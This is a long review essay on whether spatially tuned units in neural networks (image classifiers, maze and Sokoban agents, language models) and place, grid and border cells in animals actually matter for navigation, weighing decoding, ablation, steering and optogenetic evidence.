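- For place units, they counted patches of activity that covered at least 10 pixels of the rate map and at most half of the area. They took these limits from Tanni, de Cothi and Barry (2022), in *State transitions in the statistically stable place cell population*, a study of rats in large enclosures. If a pixel is one position, the smallest patch that qualifies covers 3.5 per cent of the area.
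- For head-direction units, they used the length of the resultant vector over the 24 headings.
- For border units, they compared a unit's average activity within three bins of a wall with its average activity in the centre. They did this for each wall, kept the highest score and set the cut-off at 0.5. If the score is the difference divided by the sum, a unit passes when it is more than three times as active along one wall as in the centre.

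Many units in both early and late layers of VGG-16 passed at least one of these tests. Most of these units were selective for more than one property, and a large share were selective for both place and heading. The untrained networks also contained units of all three types. The mix of types in a layer had no clear relation to how well the decoder could read position from that layer.

The tests are fairly lenient. Luo and colleagues describe no shuffle test and did not use spatial information as a criterion. Even a single pixel of the agent's camera might pass. If a pixel shows a bright window only when the agent stands in the north-east corner facing north, its brightness depends on both place and heading, and its rate map would have one bright patch. The activity of a unit that passes such a test depends on the view, which in a fixed room depends on where the agent is.

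This result is still useful because it shows that passing the tests is not evidence that a unit has a learned function. The random networks were never trained, so their spatially selective units can't have one. Nayebi and colleagues had similarly found that many units in their untrained path integrator passed the usual threshold for grid scores.

### Leaving out the most selective units

Luo and colleagues ranked the units by four measures: number of place fields, peak activity in a place field, strength of directional tuning and strength of border tuning. For each ranking, they excluded larger and larger shares of the top-scoring units. They excluded place units when reading out position, head-direction units when reading out heading, and border units when reading out distance to the wall. As a control, they excluded units at random.

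The error barely rose even when Luo and colleagues left out a large proportion of the top-ranked units, and leaving out random units gave a similar pattern. This held for all four rankings in VGG-16, and the other two designs gave much the same result. They plotted the errors as curves and based their conclusion on how similar the curves look.

Luo and colleagues also ranked the units by the size of their weights in the original decoder. Leaving out the units with the largest weights raised the error more than either of the other exclusions did, and the difference grew as more units were left out. But a new decoder could still estimate position, heading and wall distance from the remaining units. A plot of the units' spatial scores against their decoder weights showed no apparent relationship.

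A small example shows how a unit can be useful to a decoder without being spatially selective. Let $x$ be the agent's distance from the west wall, from 0 to 2, and let $s$ be the brightness of the view, which swings widely with heading but averages zero at every position. Suppose two units have the activities

$$P = 10 + 0.1x + s, \qquad Q = 10 + s.$$

The rate map of P rises by only 2 per cent from one side of the area to the other, and the map of Q is flat, so neither would be classified as a place unit or a border unit. Yet $10(P-Q) = x$, so a linear decoder can recover the distance exactly by giving P a weight of 10 and Q a weight of −10. Q carries no information about position by itself, but it gets as large a weight as P because it cancels out the brightness. Scores computed for each unit separately will not reflect this contribution.

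Decoder weights are an imperfect measure of importance too. A unit with low activity needs a larger weight to contribute as much as a more active one, unless the researcher first puts all units on a common scale. The penalty on large weights also spreads the weight across units that are near copies of each other, so each one looks unimportant.

Many units in the convolutional networks probably have near copies, because the same filter applied at two neighbouring places in the picture often gives similar values. The layers are also hard to damage because they are large. If Luo and colleagues had left out 90 per cent of the units in the last convolutional block, their decoder would still have had about 2,500.

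The random control is also weak here because most units were spatially selective, as one of the paper's reviewers pointed out. If four fifths of a layer's units pass the tests, three quarters of the remaining units still pass after the most selective fifth of the layer is removed. As with DeepMind's agent, the comparison gives little evidence about whether weakly tuned units would be enough on their own. A better comparison would give one decoder only the 50 most selective units and another only the 50 least selective. With so few inputs, a decoder could not make up for poor units by combining thousands of them.

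### Redundant information and working networks

Luo and colleagues never changed anything inside a network, which is the largest gap between their experiment and its conclusion. In a two-page conference version, they call excluding units "lesioning", although every unit stayed active.

The retrained decoder shows only that position information is redundant, not that a network can function without the excluded units. A later stage that had learned to read position from those units might fail without them, even if a newly trained decoder could read it from other units in the layer.

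The networks also weren't performing a spatial task. The trained ones recognise objects, and Luo and colleagues did not measure how excluding units would affect recognition. The untrained ones perform no task, so none of their units can be necessary for one. The experiment therefore shows that selective units aren't uniquely informative about position, but it leaves open whether a network that navigates relies on them.

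This also limits how far the result conflicts with the pruning experiments. Schøyen and colleagues found that their path integrator failed after losing 200 band-like units. A new decoder may well have been able to read the agent's position from the other units just before the pruning. The network would still have failed, because it had not learned to update position using those other units.

### A null hypothesis for cell types

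Luo and colleagues draw very broad conclusions. They argue that units resembling place, border and head-direction cells "arise in any complex network", that these units have no privileged role in spatial cognition, and that the search for cell types should be "relegated to history". In their view, neuroscientists tend to look for cells whose firing resembles the answer they already expect. For example, a researcher who wonders how an animal knows where it is looks for cells that fire in particular places, finds some, and considers the question answered.

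Their more careful argument treats the networks as a null hypothesis. Units in a network with no spatial purpose can meet the same criteria that neuroscientists use to identify spatial cells, so finding cells with a certain spatial pattern doesn't by itself show that the brain uses them for navigation. Before claiming a special role for a new cell type, neuroscientists should show that their evidence is better than such a network would produce.

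The journal eLife published *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* in August 2024 with three reviews and a provisional reply. The editors called the findings important but judged the direct evidence for the conclusion incomplete. All three reviewers saw value in the idea, and one expected many theoretical neuroscientists to sympathize with it. Their objections were mostly about how much follows from it.

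One reviewer doubted that the units were tuned like real cells. The activity of the head-direction units shown in the paper also varied a lot with position, which suggests that they responded to particular visual features. Most head-direction cells in animals vary with position weakly or not at all. The border units seemed to respond to a wall seen from a certain angle, whereas many border cells are active near a wall whichever way the animal faces. Units tuned to place regardless of heading would resemble real cells most convincingly, but they were a small minority, and the examples were more weakly tuned than place cells. Another reviewer noted that spatial cells in rodents keep working in the dark, where a network that depends on images would have no input.

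Luo and colleagues reply that they are not proposing a model of the brain, so they don't need to account for every finding about it. This is a fair answer to the point about darkness, but it doesn't fully answer the point about weak tuning, because a null hypothesis is a threat only if the real data look no better than it predicts. The reviewer asked for a comparison of the units' scores with those of recorded cells, and the paper doesn't contain one. Lenient criteria could put weakly tuned units and strongly tuned cells in the same category.

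Real place cells seem to depend partly on vision, which supports Luo and colleagues' argument. Tanni and colleagues made a virtual copy of their largest enclosure and found that, as the rats moved, the rate at which the view changed matched the rate at which place-cell population activity changed. Place fields were small and numerous near the walls, and larger and more spread out in the middle. A network driven by images could plausibly reproduce some of this.

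The reviewers also asked about grid cells. Luo and colleagues did not score their units for the hexagonal patterns typical of grid cells, and the provisional reply does not mention them. The omission matters because place, heading and wall tuning are the types most easily confused with responses to a view, whereas there is no obvious reason for a view in an ordinary room to repeat on a hexagonal lattice. The experiment therefore can't support a claim about spatial cell types in general.

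One reviewer also objected that the researchers had in effect turned the networks into navigation systems by training them to reduce errors in position. This seems mistaken, since only the decoder was trained on position. Luo and colleagues answer that linear decoding is a standard way to measure the information in a population of cells, and that it also worked on untrained networks. Another reviewer said that it is unsurprising that position can be read from many weakly tuned cells, and that this does not measure spatial cognition. To justify the claim about a privileged role, this reviewer argued, the researchers would have to make a network navigate and then lesion its tuned units. The reviewer also complained that the paper ignores experiments that manipulated such cells in animals.

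Reviewers also questioned whether anyone still holds the view that Luo and colleagues attack. One suspected that Luo and colleagues had already won the argument, and another argued that a name like "place cell" describes when a cell fires, not what it is for. Neuroscientists do still seem to disagree about the issue. The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* describes a packed and heated conference session in 2023 on whether neurons fall into functional categories. Panikkassery and Treves (2025), in *Place cells full of sound and fury, signifying nothing*, hope that a mathematical study of place-cell statistics will help free the field from "prejudiced functionalist assumptions".

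In their reply, Luo and colleagues promised to revise the paper and listed possible experiments: blurring the pictures to match rodents' poorer eyesight, trying other rooms, and altering the room to see whether the units' maps change as place cells' maps do. In December 2025, eLife still marked the paper as not revised.

### Does spatial tuning arise in any complex network?

Other studies support the weaker claim that place-like tuning does not require training on a spatial task. In *Time Makes Space*, Wang, Di Tullio and colleagues (2025) trained a recurrent network to recall sensory experiences from noisy and partly hidden observations while a simulated agent moved around. Place units emerged even though the network was never trained to output a position. *Effective computations for hippocampal place cell phenomena in sparse untrained random networks*, a preprint from October 2025, reports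 place-like units in a random network without any learning. These units had one active spot in small spaces and several in large ones, and their maps changed independently from one environment to another, as those of most place cells do.

However, both networks needed a constraint on activity. Wang and colleagues limited the total activity in the encoding layer. The random network needed inhibition that kept most units quiet and scaled each unit's activity relative to the others. Such constraints are common in brain circuits, but not every complex network has them.

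*Intrinsic dynamics of randomly clustered networks generate place fields and preplay* (2024) makes the kind of comparison with animals that the reviewer wanted from Luo and colleagues. The simulated network had random connections within and between clusters of cells, and no learning specific to the environment. The researchers compared its place fields with those of rats on their first visit to a W-shaped track, using peak firing rate, the share of the track each field covered and spatial information. The distributions were qualitatively similar but did not match exactly. This makes randomness a plausible explanation for some place fields, at least on a first visit, and provides a more demanding null hypothesis than a count of units above a threshold.

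A language model may be a counterexample to the claim that any complex network will produce place units. *From Text to Space* (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B a navigation task in a grid world described in text and found no units whose activity consistently marked a particular square, although the activity of 448 units correlated with the agent's horizontal position. Llama is far more complex than VGG-16, so complexity alone doesn't seem to produce place units. The input may explain the difference, because camera views change gradually as an agent moves, while a written description of one square need not resemble the description of the next. Luo and colleagues also used looser criteria, which some of Llama's units might have met.

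Producing grid units also seems to take more than a complex network and a stream of pictures. Li and colleagues found grid-like maps in a vision network without memory, but they had trained it to report the agent's location through simulated place cells. For their non-spatial test, they arranged pictures of digits and everyday objects on a plane, with similar ones close together, and trained a network to report each picture's position on the plane through the same place-cell code. Even with this spatial target, the network's units developed scattered spots instead of hexagonal lattices. Wang and colleagues, whose 2026 network developed both grid-like and place-like units, describe earlier work as tying place cells to the encoding of sensory experience and grid cells to path integration. If that is right, networks that only process pictures are a good null hypothesis for place cells but not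 for grid cells.

Information in a random network can be hard to use. *Pixels over Symbols* (November 2026) replaced the trained vision stage of a larger system with a random one, kept it fixed, and trained the rest as before on tasks about the category, identity and position of what the pictures showed. Accuracy fell from 0.771 to 0.596, and the models barely learned the tasks. All six training runs used the same random weights, so another random network might have done somewhat better. The tasks also differ from locating an agent in a room. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a system could navigate by a layer just because a decoder can read position from it.

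Luo and colleagues interpret their exclusions as evidence that spatial information is widely distributed across units. That may be true of single units even if the information is concentrated in a few combinations of units. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) reports such a case, though for the position of a patch within a picture. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's activity as a set of features, each a fixed pattern across many units. They identified 20 features in an image-trained transformer that encoded a patch's row or column. A decoder recovered a patch's exact position 99.7 per cent of the time with the transformer intact, 99.1 per cent after they set random features to zero, and 22.9 per cent after they set the 20 position features to zero.

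Removing the row features made a decoder much less accurate at reading the row but left the column easy to read, and removing the column features did the reverse. On a related measure of spatial structure, removing random features did little damage, even when the researchers matched them to the position features for how often and how strongly they were active. Ranking and removing single units, as Luo and colleagues did, could miss position information concentrated in features like these, because each unit may carry only a small part of every feature.

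## Maze and puzzle agents: changing a spatially tuned unit changes where the agent goes

A decoder can find position in units that a network never uses, as the experiments on image-recognition networks showed. Researchers can test directly whether an agent uses a unit by setting the unit to the value it would have if some object were in a different place, then watching where the agent goes. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) did this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* with an agent that looks for cheese in a maze. They could often send the agent to a part of the maze without cheese by changing one of the 32,768 values in a layer.

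### The maze network

The network, which Langosco and colleagues had trained earlier, has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million weights. At each step, it receives a 64-pixel-wide picture of the whole maze and either moves the agent one square or leaves it in place. It was trained by reinforcement learning on 100,000 randomly generated mazes, with a reward of 10 points whenever the agent reached the cheese. The cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares in the top right corner, so heading for that corner worked almost as well as heading for the cheese.

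When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes towards the corner. Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner separate at a point they call the decision square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them, and was less likely to do so when the cheese was far from the corner or from the decision square. Since real cheese doesn't always attract this agent, an edit that imitates cheese can't be expected to attract it more reliably.

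A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of values laid out like the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected the channels by eye and found 11 whose high values marked the cheese's position and moved when the cheese moved.

Unlike place units, these channels track an object instead of the agent. Their selectivity is also less surprising, because a convolutional filter that responds to the appearance of cheese is automatically active at the cheese's location. The network still had to learn to use that location to decide where to go, and the experiments test whether it did.

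### Copying activity from another maze

Mini and colleagues ran the network on one maze and copied the activity of the 11 channels into its run on another. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, copying from a maze with cheese in the same place should change nothing. Across 200 mazes, it changed the agent's most likely move at the decision square 11 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent when the cheese was in a different place. The channels therefore affect behaviour largely through the location of the cheese, but they also carry other information.

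As a control, Mini and colleagues copied 11 other channels chosen at random and measured how much the agent's move probabilities changed, averaged over every open square in 30 mazes.

| Channels copied | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Moving the cheese increased the change only for the cheese channels. The effect is small, perhaps because most squares in a maze offer little choice of route. The cheese channels also had a larger effect than the random channels when the cheese was not moved. Mini and colleagues suspect they had picked channels with an unusually large influence on the agent's moves.

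They don't appear to have set the 11 channels to zero, so whether the agent needs them remains untested. Their closest experiment to an ablation used all 128 channels. They recorded the layer's activity with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference while the agent was moving. This made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, and in several mazes it behaved exactly as if the cheese were hidden. A difference recorded in one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Adding the difference did not make the agent more likely to head for the cheese.

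### Moving the destination with a single value

In the simplest edit, Mini and colleagues set one value in channel 55 to +5.5, at the grid position matching the place where they wanted the agent to go. The agent often went to that region and ignored the real cheese. To measure the effect, they removed the cheese and targeted every open square in turn. For each target, they took the $n$ moves on the shortest path from the start and calculated

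$$P = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{n-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/n},$$

where $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the agent makes the correct move $a_i$ at square $s_i$. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average over all targets was 0.647 when they edited only channel 55, and 0.695 when they set one value in each of the 11 channels to +1.0.

$P$ is a typical probability per step, not a success rate. An agent that makes each correct move with probability 0.647 completes a ten-step path without a mistake 1.3 per cent of the time, and at 0.695 it does so 2.6 per cent of the time. An agent can turn back after a wrong move, so it should arrive more often than this, but we can't tell how often from $P$.

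The edits worked less well in larger mazes and for targets far from the route between the starting corner and the top right corner. The unedited agent also rarely visits such squares, and editing raised $P$ above that baseline at every distance. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit. Mini and colleagues infer that other, unidentified parts of the network also track the cheese. Alternatively, one raised value may be a poor imitation of the pattern that real cheese produces.

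General damage to the network could explain the harm done by an ablation, but it can't easily explain why the agent moves to a chosen place. The later layers must use a high value in channel 55 as a marker of where to go. This intervention is also more specific than DeepMind's fake goal code, which replaced 256 values at once. It shows that changing one value is enough to redirect the agent while the rest of the network works normally, but it doesn't show that channel 55 could guide the agent without the other channels.

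The experiment lacks a control that matters for the dispute over selectivity. Mini and colleagues compared the cheese channels with random ones when copying activity, but they don't appear to have put a value of +5.5 into a channel that does not track the cheese. Many channels might attract the agent if given a large enough value. The edit therefore shows that the network uses a strongly tuned unit, but not that it uses weakly tuned units less.

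### Planned moves in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player walks around a board and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable, so a good player has to plan. Two research groups studied agents with the same network design, called DRC. The network has three recurrent convolutional layers of 32 channels each, and it runs all three layers three times before every move. Each channel holds one value per square of the board.

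Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear decoders, called probes, on the 32 values that a layer holds for one square. One probe predicted the direction in which a box would next leave the square, and another the direction from which the agent would next enter it. "Never" was also a possible answer. For each answer $k$, the probe learns a list of 32 weights $w_k$, which can be treated as a direction in the layer's activity. To make the network represent that answer at a square with activity $g$, Bush and colleagues added the weights to the activity:

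$$g' = g + w_k.$$

Bush and colleagues made 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent chose the short route. They then added the "never" direction at squares on the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted the intervention as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random directions of similar size at the same squares.

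| Route changed | Layer | Success with probe directions | Success with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| Agent's | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| Agent's | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Box's | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Box's | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random directions succeeded surprisingly often, in about 30 per cent of levels in five of the six comparisons, though the rate varied widely between random draws. Almost any disturbance on the short route may sometimes be enough to divert the agent from it. The probe directions still did much better in every layer. The box result in layer 3 is the most convincing, because random disturbance almost never worked there.

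Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder test by editing an agent's activity while it played standard difficult levels instead of levels built to offer two routes. Their edit raised a probe's output for the chosen answer to a set level and reduced its outputs for the other directions to zero. The table compares each probe's F1 score for predicting the agent's behaviour with how often editing along that probe had the intended effect. F1 penalises both misses and false alarms. The best-case figure counts a success if any of the alternative answers worked.

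| What the probe predicts | Prediction (F1, out of 100) | Edit succeeded, average | Edit succeeded, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of a box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box moves next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box predicted well, but editing along it did almost nothing. This is direct evidence from a working agent that a decoder can succeed using activity that has little influence on behaviour. The box-direction edits did change the agent's route, but usually not for long. When the editing stopped, the agent tended to form a better plan and follow it. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that because their edit changed only one square, it left contradictory information about the plan at the others.

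The two groups' results for the agent's own direction seem to conflict, since edits to it succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time in one study and 7 per cent in the other. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) suggest this is because the channels for the agent's path affect its next move only when it isn't pushing a box. In the levels that Bush and colleagues built for this test, the agent had to walk to the boxes before it could push any, whereas in ordinary play it pushes boxes much of the time.

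The 2025 study also used single channels in place of probes. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels and called 59 of them path channels. Of these, 20 represent the planned path of a box, 10 represent the agent's path, and 29 combine several directions. In a "box right" channel, for instance, a high value at a square means that a box there will go right. Of the other 37 channels, eight represent the next move, eight mainly mark the locations of targets, boxes or the agent, and 21 have no clear meaning.

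Taufeeque and colleagues then edited the channels at 10,000 moments of play to try to change the agent's next move. Editing the box-path channels worked 86.3 per cent of the time and editing the agent-path channels 53.2 per cent, compared with best-case scores of 82.5 and 20.7 per cent for the earlier probes. They conclude that the probes had given weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. Editing the next-move channels worked about 99 per cent of the time, but those channels feed the output so directly that changing them is close to changing the move itself.

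### A matched ablation

In the 2025 study, Taufeeque and colleagues also ran an ablation that controlled for the number of channels. At each step, they erased what a channel had stored and let the network recompute its value from the board and the remaining channels. The channel stayed active but could no longer carry a plan from one step to the next.

| Channels whose memory was erased | Fall in the share of levels solved |
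|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 random path channels | 41.3% |
| All 37 other channels | 10.5% |

Erasing path channels did about four times as much harm as erasing an equal number of other channels. But this compares channels that store a plan with channels that mostly don't, and some of the other channels are also strongly spatial, such as the location channels, which mark squares as clearly as path channels do. Erasing the location channels' memory should do little harm because the agent can see the boxes and targets at every step, so the small loss doesn't mean that the agent could manage without these channels.

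Another experiment supports the interpretation of the path channels. Some connections extend a planned path from one square to the next. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied these by 1.4, the agent solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. This improvement would be hard to predict without a roughly correct account of what the channels do. The researchers analyzed only one network in detail, but they found similar channels and connections in four others that they trained independently.

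### When an edit creates an unnatural state

Like an ablation, an edit can push a network into a state it would never reach on its own. Mini and colleagues chose +5.5 by trying a range of values on one maze. Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that strong edits could make the agent act at random, while weak ones had no effect. Copying activity from another maze is safer because the network itself produced those values, but the combination may still be new if it reflects the cheese in one maze and the walls in another.

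Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, show that the path of an edit matters too. They moved a network's activity either in a straight line or along the curved surface on which its natural activity lies. Straight-line edits left that surface and produced unnatural outputs, while edits along it produced behaviour close to normal. For example, halfway between the activity patterns for two opposite points on a ring of band units, every unit is about equally active, which corresponds to no position. A test of whether a toroidal population tracks position should therefore shift its activity around the torus, not across the middle.

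Failed edits are also hard to interpret. Probes could decode maze connections from transformers trained to solve mazes, but researchers had struggled to edit those representations. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) found a likely reason: one network represented each connection with two features, one specific to that connection and one more generic. Editing along a probe's single direction also disturbed the generic feature. An edit may therefore fail because it is poorly targeted, even if the network uses the information. A successful edit is stronger evidence, but an edit that sets a value far outside its normal range may work through a route the network rarely uses.

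### Language models

For single units in language models, the evidence is still mostly correlational. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, found neurons in Llama-2 models whose activity on a place's name follows its real coordinates. They set two of these neurons to zero, one at a time, and listed the ten sentences where this most harmed next-word prediction. Many concerned climate for one neuron and Europe for the other. Those topics are plausible for space neurons, but the worst ten cases don't show an average effect, and there was no comparison with other neurons. Setting a neuron that tracks dates to chosen values changed the decade the model predicted, but they report no such test of a space neuron. Later studies edited patterns across many units. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, pushed GPT-Neo's activity for city names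 towards the correct coordinates, which raised its accuracy at naming the country by only 0.18 percentage points. Pushing it away cut accuracy to almost zero, though general damage could do the same. When they gave Tokyo the coordinates of Buenos Aires, a classifier reading the model's last layer gave South American countries higher scores, but not high enough to change its answer. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that steering changed a model's answers about the relative positions of objects in 446 of 600 cases. It always worked for "above", "below" and "left", but only 5 per cent of the time for "behind".

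### Ablating place-like units during navigation

Recent studies of navigating agents often describe place-like units, but tuning alone doesn't show whether the agents need them. In *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator* (2025), units developed place fields that shifted when the reward moved. *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* (2026) describes units tuned to regions of a maze or to particular paths through it.

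*From Text to Space* did test the units, by silencing them in the Llama model that navigated a five-by-five grid described in text. The intact model reached the goal in 59 per cent of trials. Its success rate was 62 per cent after silencing the units whose activity followed the agent's position in all six text formats, and 55 per cent after silencing 286 units that predicted whether a move would bring the agent closer to the goal. If each figure comes from 100 trials, as in the study's main experiments, these differences could easily be chance, and the test could have missed a moderate loss. Silencing every unit that predicted correct moves in the format used for the test made the model incoherent, but this removed 59.7 per cent of all its units, so the result is weak evidence about navigation.

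The model also had little need for an internal map in this task. In the format used for the ablations, the text included the coordinates of both the agent and the goal at every step, so the model could choose a correct move by comparing them.

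## What interventions on place and grid cells in animals show

Luo and colleagues concluded from image-recognition networks that place, border and head-direction cells have no privileged role in spatial cognition. One reviewer replied that experimenters had already changed animals' behaviour by manipulating place cells, and cited two studies. Both are good evidence that place cells affect behaviour, but only one included a comparison that bears on whether well-tuned cells matter more than poorly tuned ones.

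### Activating place cells

In *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020) intervened on chosen cells in mice. They trained the mice to run along a two-metre virtual track with their heads held still. To earn sugar water, a mouse had to wait three seconds in one zone and lick at least three times there. More than ten licks elsewhere ended the trial.

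The mice had two added proteins in the cells of CA1, a part of the hippocampus. One glows when the cell is active, and the other makes the cell fire when light hits it. The researchers could therefore watch about 600 cells at once, find the roughly 27 per cent with a place field on the track (a stretch where the cell is active), and use a laser to activate a chosen group later in the same session. They activated the group for one second each time the mouse crossed a point near the middle of the track, before the reward zone.

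| Cells activated in mid-track | Sessions (mice) | Licking at that point | Time spent past the reward zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place cells for the reward zone | 12 (8) | Rose | Fell |
| Place cells for the start of the track | 9 (7) | No detectable rise | Rose |
| Cells without a place field | 10 (6) | No detectable rise | No detectable change |
| None | 12 (9) | No detectable rise | No detectable change |

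On average, only about 15 of the targeted reward-zone cells responded to the light, yet the mice licked more at a place where they normally kept running. Seven mice received both reward-zone and start-zone stimulation, and the p-value of 0.016 for the difference in licking is the lowest the test can give with seven animals. Licking must therefore have increased more in all seven when the light activated reward-zone cells than when it activated start-zone cells. Activating start-zone cells made the mice spend more time beyond the reward zone, which would be expected if they took themselves to be nearer the start than they were and so ran too far.

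The laser probably also activated some cells above or below the layer the researchers could see. Activating place cells suppressed other place cells, including some that would normally have been active just after the stimulation point. Afterwards, many place fields had moved towards the middle of the track, and mice whose reward-zone cells had been active there licked less in the real reward zone. Suppression alone can't explain the extra licking, because activating start-zone cells caused suppression too. A harder problem is that the reward zone was also where the mouse expected sugar, so some of the 15 cells may have signalled the reward, or the act of stopping to lick, more than the location.

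The row for cells without a place field describes the animal test closest to the comparisons made in networks. The light activated more of these cells than place cells, but behaviour didn't detectably change. The test was uneven, though, because Robinson and colleagues could choose reward-zone cells that all represented the same location. Cells without place fields have no common location, so activating a group of them gives the mouse no particular reason to lick, even if the brain normally reads position from such cells in combination. The result rules out general excitation as the cause of the licking, but it doesn't show that a mouse could navigate without its untuned cells.

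### Rewarding one cell's spikes during sleep

The reviewer's other example is also an intervention, though the experimenters neither activated nor silenced the cell. In *Explicit memory creation during sleep demonstrates a causal role of place cells in navigation*, de Lavilléon, Lacroix and colleagues (2015) tried to separate a place cell's firing from the animal's location. The two nearly always go together while a mouse is awake, but place cells also fire during sleep, when the animal is lying still.

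Researchers identified one place cell in each mouse and let the mouse sleep for an hour. Every time that cell fired, a computer sent a pulse of current into the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of fibres whose stimulation mice find rewarding. Each mouse received roughly 570 pulses in slow-wave sleep and very few in dreaming sleep. After waking, five mice spent four to five times as long in the cell's place field as they had before, and they reached it sooner. The preference weakened after the first two one-minute trials, as a learned preference should when no reward follows. Pulses that were too weak or badly placed to be rewarding produced no preference.

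The result is striking because the experiment used only one cell per animal and the mice had never received a reward in the place they went to. The new memory's link to that place must have come from the spikes. But as Robinson and colleagues object, a pulse triggered by one cell also rewards whatever else is active at that moment, and place cells with neighbouring fields tend to fire together. The experiment therefore shows that a pattern of activity including the cell represents the place, but it can't separate the cell's contribution from that of the rest of the pattern.

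The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. De Lavilléon and colleagues report a p-value of 0.043, but it comes from an approximation that works poorly in small samples. When five out of five animals change in the same direction, the exact two-sided p-value is 0.0625. The experimenters also knew which condition each mouse was in and did not assign mice at random. A four- to five-fold change is hard to attribute to those flaws alone, but the experiment is worth repeating with more animals. The experimenters never paired reward with the spikes of a cell that had no place field, so the experiment doesn't show how such cells compare with place cells.

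### Disrupting grid cells

The best-known intervention on grid cells is genetic. Gil, Ancau and colleagues (2017), in *Impaired path integration in mice with disrupted grid cell firing*, removed NMDA receptors from the entorhinal cortex and neighbouring areas in mice. These receptors respond to glutamate, the brain's main excitatory signal, and much of learning depends on them. Removing them disrupted the grid cells' firing but reportedly left other spatial cells in the entorhinal cortex and the hippocampus unaffected. The mice were worse at path integration, which Gil and colleagues attribute to the loss of normal grid firing. This seems to be the experiment Dorrell and Whittington meant when they described a disruption of grid cells that spared other spatial cells.

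Clark and Nolan (2023), in *Anchoring of grid fields selectively enhances localisation by path integration*, are more cautious. They note that the deletion occurred during development, extended beyond the entorhinal cortex, and left other kinds of spatial behaviour intact. The intact behaviour supports a specific role for grid firing in path integration. But a mouse that grows up without these receptors may have many altered connections, and a cell can change in ways that don't appear in its rate map. Clark and Nolan therefore find it difficult to say whether the loss of grid firing caused the deficit or both resulted from another change in the circuit.

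Other genetic changes point in the same direction and share the weakness:

- Allen, Gil and colleagues (2014), in *Impaired Path Integration and Grid Cell Spatial Periodicity in Mice Lacking GluA1-Containing AMPA Receptors*, studied mice without part of another glutamate receptor. Their grid patterns were less regular and they were worse at finding their way home. Earlier work had already found that place cells in such mice are less selective.
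- Deleting a gene called HCN1 from the entorhinal cortex stretched the spacing of the grid and impaired navigation, according to NYSCF's *Uncovering the Secrets Of Our Internal GPS*, an account by the stem-cell foundation that supports one of the researchers. It also enlarged the place cells' fields, so either change could have caused the trouble.
- In *Disruption of the grid cell network in a mouse model of early Alzheimer's disease*, mice carrying a gene linked to the disease had disrupted grid cells, while their other spatial cells seemed normal. In complete darkness, the probability that an affected adult arrived at its refuge when it first touched the wall was 29 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for a healthy adult. The homing test used separate mice from those with recording implants, so the researchers could not check whether the mice with the worst grids were the worst at homing.

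The evidence that grid cells matter for path integration is stronger because it comes from four different genetic changes, whose side effects should differ. But none of these experiments disrupted a comparable number of non-grid cells. If most cells in this part of the cortex help with path integration, disrupting any large group of them might have the same effect.

### Evidence against a special role for the best-tuned cells

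These non-grid cells are numerous, and most are spatially tuned. Diehl, Hon and colleagues (2017), in *Grid and Nongrid Cells in Medial Entorhinal Cortex Represent Spatial Location*, recorded 345 entorhinal cells in seven rats. They compared each cell with shuffled versions of its own activity, whereas earlier studies had pooled the shuffled data of all cells. A cell counted as spatial if it scored higher than 95 per cent of its own shuffles both on spatial information and on how well its maps from the two halves of a session agreed. About 95 per cent of cells passed. Grid cells made up 17.7 per cent of all recorded cells and border cells 9.3 per cent, while 67.5 per cent had reliable maps that fitted no named pattern.

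Diehl and colleagues then changed the box and measured how far each cell's map moved. The figures are the median shift beyond the shift they measured when the rat returned to an identical box.

| What changed | Grid cells | Non-grid spatial cells |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the box | 1.3 cm | 13.1 cm |
| Colour of the box | 2.8 cm | 15.3 cm |
| Room | 20.9 cm | 28.9 cm |

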